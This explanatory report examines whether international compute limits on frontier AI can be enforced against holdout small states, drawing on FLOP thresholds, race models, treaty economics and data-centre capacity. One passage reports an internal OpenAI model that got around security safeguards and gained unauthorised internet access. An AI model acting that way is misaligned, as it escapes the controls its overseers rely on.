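# Can international limits on frontier AI be enforced when small states and state-backed investors compete?

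## What would a limit on frontier AI be, and what would enforcing it involve?

A frontier AI system is a model at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached. Some researchers, politicians and campaigners want states to agree on a ceiling for such systems, or to stop building more capable ones for a time. They fear that the next models will help attackers make weapons, push rival powers into an arms race or escape human control. No treaty sets such a ceiling today. The standard objection is that a limit would bind only the states that comply, while a government outside the agreement or a wealthy state fund would build what the others had given up. The strength of this objection depends on what a limit would forbid and what a state would need to break it.

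### How a frontier model is made

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Programmers don't choose these numbers; they are set through training. Developers collect and clean a huge amount of text, images and other data, then run it through the model. Whenever the model gets something wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. In post-training, developers show the model good answers or reward it for correct ones, which takes less computing but a lot of skilled labour. They then add filters, search tools and a user interface to turn the model into a product. Developing a leading system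 from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The chips need electricity on the scale of a city. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. These figures come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's hardware. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training, and the rest to inference, which is running finished models for users. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, so a rule on chips would reach them largely through those companies.

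The price people usually quote for a model covers only its final training run. The company also pays for earlier experiments, artificial training data and models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up about 10% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were about 12% and 23%. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a latecomer who can learn that from the leaders might match them for a fraction of the original cost. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

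### FLOP and training compute

Nearly every proposed limit uses the same unit, the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, such as 3.5 × 7.1 (*Data-Centric AI Governance*, 2024). Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week, and a thousand perform 1.9 × 10²³.

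Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars with a simple formula:

cost = total FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The share of peak speed that chips achieve matters because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Nvidia's H100, the field's usual reference chip, has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At a quarter of that peak and $2 per chip-hour, both within the ranges that Denain and Wu use, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. Fifty thousand chips would finish it in three months.

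Frontier developers have already exceeded that size. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of known size as of mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A rougher calculation on the forum LessWrong, under the post *My picture of the present in AI*, gives about 10²⁷ FLOP for the newest models, assuming a company runs 200,000 H100s for three months at 40% of their peak. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training about 3.5-fold.

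### Why compute is the usual target

A government that wanted to restrain AI development could in principle target data, algorithms, researchers or compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for compute. A large AI data centre can cover several football fields and needs heavy cooling and power equipment, so outsiders can usually find it. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast they run. Very few firms make the chips, so a small number of governments can monitor or restrict the supply.

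The other inputs lack most of these properties. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm or dataset. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Researchers are scarce, but talent is hard to measure, and in a free country the state is not allowed to tell people what to think about or whom to work with.

Training compute is a plausible target for a limit because capability has tended to rise fairly predictably with it, and a regulator can estimate it before the model exists. Heim and Koessler nevertheless call it an imperfect proxy for risk. They would use it as a first filter to select models for closer examination, and would generally let other tests decide which precautions a developer must take. A ban above a fixed number of FLOP would instead use compute alone to decide which models are prohibited. Yet improvements after pre-training can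 raise a model's abilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Developers can also run a finished model for longer on each question to get better answers, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found no existing threshold law that imposes any duty based on that kind of computing.

### The kinds of limit

A compute threshold applies a rule to every training run that uses more than a set amount of computation, and the rule may be mild. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents, but may still train a larger one. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

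Proposals for an international agreement use the same unit for outright bans. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a numerical ceiling: a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table compares these ceilings with existing rules and models, and gives the cost of a run of each size at the prices assumed above.

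| Training compute (FLOP) | What lies at this size | Rough cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Ban in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | $2 million |
| 10²⁵ | Ban in *Building the Pause Button*; duties under the EU's AI Act | $20 million |
| 10²⁶ | Reporting under the revoked US order | $225 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | $1.1 billion |
| 10²⁷ | Bans in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*; rough estimate for the newest models | $2.2 billion |

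The ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand, and the choice among them largely determines who could break the agreement. A ban at 10²⁷ would keep the frontier roughly where it is now, and only an actor with billions of dollars and a very large data centre could violate it. A ban at 10²⁴ leaves a much wider margin of safety, but a mid-sized company could carry out a run of that size, and a rich small state could do so more easily.

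A cap on chip clusters limits the speed of the hardware rather than the size of the training run. *A Narrow Path* would forbid clusters faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* would allow ten times that. Such a cap would mainly slow training, which gives other states time to find the cluster. Even at full speed, a cluster of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Either cap would also affect existing facilities. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate.

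Limits on hardware leave developers free to look for methods that need less of it, so some proposals would also ban certain research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, though they admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Governments would have to monitor these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because research can't be counted the way hardware can.

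A pause is any of these limits with an end date or a condition for lifting it. Advocates propose lengths from a few years to the decades that the institute's draft allows for. If the chips stay in place during a pause, work can resume quickly, and if one government broke the agreement, the others might have little time to react.

The mildest limits would let development continue, subject to checks. In *International law and advanced AI*, Baker (2024) describes how states could require a model to pass agreed safety tests before release, or require a developer to notify other governments before training begins or wait for their approval. A test before release keeps a dangerous model from the public, but by then the model exists, and its developer can use it or a thief can steal it. Approval before training avoids that, but governments would have to judge a model that nobody has yet been able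 to examine.

### Agreeing, verifying and enforcing

To agree on a limit, states must settle what it forbids, who interprets it and who may change it. Private companies train nearly all frontier models, so each government would then have to write the limit into its own law. Baker expects states to keep the main responsibility for dealing with breaches.

Verification means checking whether the parties follow the rule. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines it as one party's ability to attest to another's actions, if possible without exposing the other's secrets. Existing legal thresholds depend on figures that developers report about themselves, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, and no jurisdiction has an independent technical means of checking them.

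Enforcement means preventing violations or deterring them, whether by denying the violator what it needs, by penalties or by force. It can fail even when verification works perfectly. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a government starts one on 10,000 H100s at 40% of their peak throughput. The run will cross the limit in about a month. Inspectors may notice in the first week, but the government can still finish the run unless somebody can cut off the power or threaten a penalty that outweighs the model's value to it. Much of the technical literature stops at detection. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, leave open what response would deter a violator.

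People conflate the two tasks partly because the same tools serve both. A register of chips shows where they are, and suppliers can also use it to decide whom to refuse. Some proposed chips could report what they were computing and block what the agreement forbids. The tasks are easier to tell apart in the case of a holdout, a state that never joined or has left. It has promised nothing and doesn't have to admit inspectors, so the other states must watch it from outside and stop it by withholding supplies, by pressure or by force. A treaty could verify its members' conduct to everyone's satisfaction and still not constrain a holdout, which is the kind of state the standard objection is about.

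### Four answers to the question

One answer is that limits are enforceable because few states control the chips. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. If the governments with power over that supply chain blocked sales to anyone outside the agreement, a holdout would lack the chips to train a frontier model even if it had the money and ambition to do so.

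The opposite answer is that limits are unenforceable because someone will always break the agreement or stay out of it. A state that carries on stands to gain more as more of the others hold back. Even supporters of a halt partly agree. Scher and colleagues guess that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

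A third view is that enforcement depends on which states back the limit. A dominant power, or the United States and China together, could offer other states protection and access to AI in return for joining, and could sanction those that refused. Scher and colleagues hold this view and expect that the two countries together could bring in nearly every other country or suppress what the rest tried to build.

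The last answer relies on threats of sabotage and could in principle work without a treaty. A state that feared a rival's project could warn that it would disable the data centre by cyber or physical attack before training finished. If the rival believed the warning, it would have little reason to begin.

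## Why might one state outside an agreement undo it?

The standard objection assumes that a state gains by building while others hold back. The usual model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI development or build. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

| | B restrains | B builds |
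|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by restraining. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by restraining. So whatever B does, A does better by building, and the same is true for B. Both therefore build and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both restrained. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. A treaty that only records a promise to restrain does not change these payoffs.

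People use the term "prisoner's dilemma" loosely. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies it to American AI companies, which might all be safer if they slowed together but fear defeat if they slow alone. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. In a true prisoner's dilemma, A's confidence that B will hold back gives A no reason to do the same, because A gets 4 by building alone. Wagman's condition fits what game theorists call an assurance game, in which A gets less from building alone (say 2 instead of 4) than from mutual restraint.

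In an assurance game, inspections can be enough to sustain a treaty, since a state that sees its rival holding back wants to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, violators must also face a penalty.

### Any builder, or only the one in front?

With more than two states, whether one holdout can undo an agreement depends largely on what the members fear. They may fear the system itself, because a model above some level of capability could escape its developers' control. In that case, it matters little whose data centre the model runs in. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the least careful participant sets everyone's level of safety. If five holdouts each have an independent 5% chance of building such a system, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With twenty holdouts, it is about 64%.

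A state that built frontier AI would suffer from any disaster it caused, so a government that feared that outcome would have little wish to build, even without a treaty. The dangerous holdout is one that doubts the risk or trusts its own engineers to manage it. The more governments that could build frontier AI, the more likely it is that at least one is this optimistic.

The other fear is falling behind. If being first is what matters, for military or commercial reasons, a holdout is a problem only if it can overtake the states in the agreement. Scher and colleagues guess that the next competitor after the United States and China is a couple of years behind. If so, a one-year pause by those two wouldn't let anybody overtake them, but a ten-year pause might.

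A follower's speed also depends on the leader's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker American models to distil, which means training their own models on the outputs. A small state with less research of its own should depend on the leaders even more. Slowing the leaders helps less against a project that can already reach the dangerous level with known methods.

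Fear of falling behind can also stop a state from signing. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal treatment. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins and ends the race. Its AI then works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

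A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the cut brings a gain of ε*se*/μ. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

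s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger μ means more, because raw capability then decides the race and cutting corners gains little. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
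|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving enmity lowers the risk for five ignorant teams from 60% to 20%. More teams don't always increase the risk. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones gamble, and if μ is high enough, having more teams makes a weak winner less likely.

In the model, when capabilities are public, the leader gives up only as much safety as it must to keep the runner-up from competing. If the gap between them is Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, so the race becomes more dangerous as the gap narrows. This is a problem for treaties because inspectors who report each state's progress also tell its rivals how close they are. However, the model leaves out any agreement to stop, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust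 an agreement needs.

The model is less alarming about small states than the rising percentages suggest. It gives every team the same range of possible capabilities, which is a poor description of Qatar or Singapore next to the United States. In the public case, only the gap between first and second place affects the leader's safety, so a distant third team has no effect. A small state would begin to matter if it came close to the leaders, or if a treaty held them back long enough for it to catch up.

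### Treaties without an outside enforcer

Environmental economists have studied the holdout problem for decades, because no world government can make a country cut its pollution. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asks which treaties can survive when countries are free to stay out or leave. In this literature, a treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

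In a simplified example, ten identical states can each restrain themselves at a cost of $10 billion, and each state's restraint is worth $4 billion to every one of the ten, itself included. If all ten restrain themselves, each gains $30 billion. One state acting alone would lose $6 billion, two would lose $2 billion each, and three would gain $2 billion each. If one of the three left, the other two would lose money by continuing, so they would have no reason to. The state that left would then lose its own $2 billion gain, so it prefers to stay.

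If a fourth state joins, each member gains $6 billion, but a member that leaves gains $12 billion, because the other three carry on and the state that left pays nothing. One therefore leaves, and the treaty settles at three members out of ten, with the outsiders doing better than the members.

Barrett's own two models are richer. In one, countries meet repeatedly and can punish past violations, but only with punishments that the other countries would still rather carry out than forgive the violator and start afresh. Both models imply that treaties can do little when many countries share the resource.

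Punishments for breaking an AI treaty must be credible. The obvious threat is that everyone else will start building frontier AI again, but that would recreate the danger the treaty was meant to remove, so a violator might reasonably doubt that the others would follow through.

Frontier AI may differ from pollution in two ways, with opposite implications for small states. A small country that stays out of a climate treaty adds only its own emissions, and the members keep most of the benefit. If any single dangerous AI system could cause a catastrophe, a small country outside an AI agreement could destroy nearly all of the agreement's benefit. But Barrett's pessimism concerns large numbers of countries. If only a handful can build a frontier system, the bargaining that matters is among them.

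The term "self-enforcing" can mislead. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements*, note that it describes whether states stay in a treaty, and that most analyses of self-enforcing agreements ignore whether members comply. In their model, members pay for an independent body to monitor compliance, but this would still not constrain states outside the treaty.

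In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to discourage countries from staying out of a climate agreement. Club members would cut emissions and put a uniform tariff on imports from every non-member. In his simulations, groups without penalties were stable only if they cut emissions very little, but fairly small tariffs held a large group together. A threat of tariffs is also more credible than a threat to resume polluting, because tariffs harm the members much less.

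A small trading economy has a lot to lose from exclusion, and the members would usually lose little by excluding it. A state that sells them oil or gas is in a stronger position. Members of an AI club can also refuse to sell chips to an outsider, whereas a climate club can't keep outsiders from benefiting from a stable climate.

### When does a state comply?

Tariffs and chip denial work on different parts of a state's decision. Let *q* be the chance that a forbidden project succeeds, *b* the gain if it does, *p* the chance that others detect it and *L* the loss they then impose. A state that simply compares expected gains and losses complies if

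q × b < p × L

Suppose success is worth $100 billion, the chance of detection is 80% and the penalty is $20 billion. The expected penalty is then $16 billion, so a state gains from defecting only if its chance of success is above 16%. A state with a 5% chance complies because its expected gain is $5 billion, while one with a 30% chance expects $30 billion and defects.

The next table starts from the second state and changes one thing at a time, except in the last row, which combines chip denial with a bigger prize.

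| Case | Expected gain | Expected penalty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.3, as above | $30 billion | $16 billion | Defects |
| Detection is certain | $30 billion | $20 billion | Defects |
| Penalty rises to $40 billion | $30 billion | $32 billion | Complies |
| Chip denial cuts q to 0.05 | $5 billion | $16 billion | Complies |
| Chip denial, but success is worth $1 trillion | $50 billion | $16 billion | Defects |

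Even perfect detection fails to deter this state, because the penalty is too small. The members could raise the penalty above $37.5 billion, if they were willing to impose it, or they could withhold chips. A rich government without chips could still try with smuggled hardware, older processors or rented computing, but it would be less likely to finish. Withholding chips also works before any violation, so the members don't have to catch the state first or agree afterwards on how to punish it. The state's attempts to get around the restriction may also reveal the project, which raises *p*.

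The formula leaves out the project's cost, but a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $2 billion, which is small beside a $100 billion prize. A bigger weakness is that nobody knows *b*, the value of a frontier system to the state that had it. A government that thought its survival was at stake might value the system above any penalty. To deter it, chip denial would have to push the chance of success close to zero.

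### How AI companies describe the dilemma

Many people who build frontier systems say they are in such a race. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that they and their countries' governments are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but they didn't ask anybody to pause yet. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

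One signatory was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In September, Amodei (2026) set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and speed limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two require rivals to act too, and Amodei argued that coordination would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

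Companies have nevertheless slowed down on their own for short periods. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls this delay very substantial and writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

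The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, even though six weeks is long compared with a lead of a few months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

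Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if this lasted throughout the period of rapid acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from Lifland's group and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 37 days. During each wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

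Anthropic may have given up very little by delaying, so its delay is weak evidence that a company would accept a serious loss of position for the sake of safety. Amodei doesn't propose to go much further alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so slowing down at home can't be enough.

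RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, uses a simple calculation to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic wins the race and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic stops, the chance is 60%. If it continues and has a one-in-three chance of winning, the overall chance of things going well is about 67%. This assumes that Anthropic's participation doesn't change either percentage. If it makes everyone hurry, and that lowers both by more than seven points, Anthropic would do better to leave. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

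Rivals also have a commercial reason to distrust the leader's terms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that affected all developers equally would tend to preserve its lead. This commercial interest doesn't make the dilemma any less real.

### Mistaken beliefs about the prize

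The calculations so far take the value of winning as given, but a race can also start because governments misjudge that value. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, that is an enmity close to 1. The same article quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thinks that racing at all costs "seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously.

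The compliance formula can accommodate Pachocki's point. Suppose the state with a 30% chance of success and a prize of $100 billion comes to believe that its system, if built, would have a 30% chance of causing a disaster that cost it $300 billion. Success would then be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or minus $20 billion, so the state would not want to build even if nobody was monitoring it. If it put the chance of disaster at 5%, it would value success at $80 billion and go ahead.

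Governments may also overrate how long a lead lasts. If competitors are usually a few months behind, as Amodei writes, the winner may get a few months' advantage rather than lasting dominance. But past leads are an uncertain guide, because a company that automated AI research first might use that automation to pull further ahead. Many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* work for companies that believe they are close to automating AI research.

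Better evidence about the risks could therefore weaken the incentive to defect, and it would cost much less than sanctions. But it would have to persuade every government able to build frontier AI, including those that suspect the leaders in AI of exaggerating the danger to protect their position.

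## Which small states could build a frontier system?

A small state could undo a limit on frontier AI only if it could get near the frontier, either now or after the leaders had stopped. Some rich small states already host data centres, some own shares in AI companies, and a few develop their own models. A state can be strong in one of these roles and nearly absent from the others.

A state that hosts data centers supplies land, electricity and permits, but the company that rents the chips usually decides what they compute. A state that owns shares in a developer gets part of the profits and sometimes a say in how the company is run, but a minority stake doesn't entitle it to the model's weights. A state that develops its own models has the weights and the people who know how to train new ones. Of these three roles, only developing a model can break a limit on training, though a host state's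 police can physically reach the machines.

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the industry into 137 positions and separates the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where the work happens. Swiss companies hold nine of these positions, but work in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov point out that neither the headquarters nor the work alone gives a government control. Data centres can also be in a different country from the company's headquarters. Epoch AI tracks two AI data centres that DayOne, a company based in Singapore, has across the border in Malaysia.

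### What a frontier run takes

At 40% of its peak speed, one H100 does this much in a day:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Dividing the size of a training run by this number, and then by the number of chips, gives the time it takes.

| Training compute (FLOP) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
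| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 40 years | 4 years | 145 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

A thousand AI chips cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so almost any state that can get them could train a model above a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, but very few states could assemble 100,000 chips.

These times are probably too long for the newest models. The calculation uses 16-bit arithmetic, but the H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit, which is less precise. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists its 8-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second. A comment under *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that most frontier developers now pre-train in 8-bit. If so, all the times in the table fall by about half.

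A developer with few chips can't make up for the shortage by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who starts later with better chips and methods will get a better model. Completing a run the size of Grok 4's within nine months takes more than 50,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The nine-month limit assumes that chips and methods keep improving. If a treaty halted development everywhere else, a holdout could train more slowly on fewer chips, but other states would have more time to notice the run.

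The first phase of Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi, should provide as much computing power as 253,000 H100s, use 200 megawatts and cost $7.6 billion, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. At that rate, computing power equal to 100,000 H100s would need about 80 megawatts and cost about $3 billion. Cooling and other equipment would add 20–50% to the power needed.

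Renting is cheaper for a single run. The earlier figure of $1.1 billion for Grok 4's training compute assumed that the chips ran at 25% of peak speed. At 40%, the cost would be about $700 million. *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart based on Epoch AI's data, also shows the most expensive run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023.

The final training run is only part of the cost. If it took 10–23% of the research computing budget, as it did at the three companies Epoch AI examined, computing for a project of Grok 4's size would cost between $3 billion and $7 billion. The leading companies now spend far more than that, but much of the money goes on serving customers, which a holdout that only wanted a powerful model wouldn't need to do. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly half of what the Swiss federal government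 spends in a year, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

Building a frontier system takes fewer people than one might expect from its cost. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, credited about 200 people in its report on DeepSeek-V3, a model that came close to the leading American models at the end of 2024. A frontier company employs thousands, but many of them work on products and sales.

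The compute needed to train a frontier model is also rising. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects that there will be about 30 by the start of 2027. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a frontier model in 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ for one in 2028. On these estimates, a small state planning a data centre today would need about fifteen times as much compute to match the 2028 frontier as the 2026 one, unless a limit stops the increase.

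### Who has the computing

Comparisons between countries usually count chips in H100-equivalents. The count is each chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100, multiplied by the number of chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to estimates from customs records in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The remaining 18% of the 2025 total is about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, so a training run on 100,000 would need less than 4% of the computing power outside those two countries. In principle, enough hardware for a violation already exists there, but it is spread over dozens of countries, and American companies own much of it.

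Epoch AI estimates that five of those companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This is close to the share located in the United States, but the two measures differ because these companies also build data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5%. That count excludes smuggled chips, which may partly explain why China's share by owner differs from its share by location.

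AI developers don't always own the chips they use. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, which rents its chips, used between 10% and 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and the leading developers together probably used less than half. A state can likewise train a model on machines in another country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many of the large systems it maps are available through cloud services, so their location doesn't show who uses them.

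Frontier training is more concentrated among countries than AI chips are. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing used to train frontier models, according to Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data up to August 2026.

### How far behind the national models are

Few national projects publish their training compute, but a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

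Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word in the training text), two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Falcon 180B, which Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table uses the same rule for the Qatari and Swiss models. The Saudi figure is a low-precision estimate by Epoch AI.

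| Model | Country | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4's compute, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar Star | Qatar | 2024 | 4 × 10²² | 12,000 |
| Falcon 180B | United Arab Emirates | 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 130 |
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 80 |
| Metabrain | Saudi Arabia | 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 45 |

Three of these four states have already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. If the ceiling were 10²⁵ FLOP, only Metabrain would exceed it, though the estimate is too rough to be sure.

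The compute gap between small states' models and the leading ones seems to have grown. GPT-4 took roughly five times as much compute as Falcon 180B, which was released the same year. Grok 4 took about 80 times as much as Apertus, released within a few months of it. The comparison is loose because Falcon and Apertus come from different countries with different aims, but it is consistent with the growth in leading developers' spending. Compute somewhat overstates the gap in ability, because newer methods get more from each operation.

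### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE is the small state most likely to have frontier-scale hardware on its soil soon. The first two buildings of Stargate UAE are due to open in December 2026. Epoch AI's page on the site, updated on 23 November, still listed no operating capacity. Epoch AI projects 200 megawatts for December, based on a year-old satellite image and the progress of a similar site in Ajman. It expects the site to reach a full gigawatt, or about 2 million H100-equivalents, by early 2028.

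At 40% of peak speed, the first phase could match Grok 4's training compute in about 57 days and reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 114. Using 8-bit arithmetic, the full one-gigawatt site could perform 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the forum estimate for a frontier model in 2028, in about five months. The finished site would therefore be large enough for a frontier run even if the leaders kept training larger models, provided it was used for nothing else.

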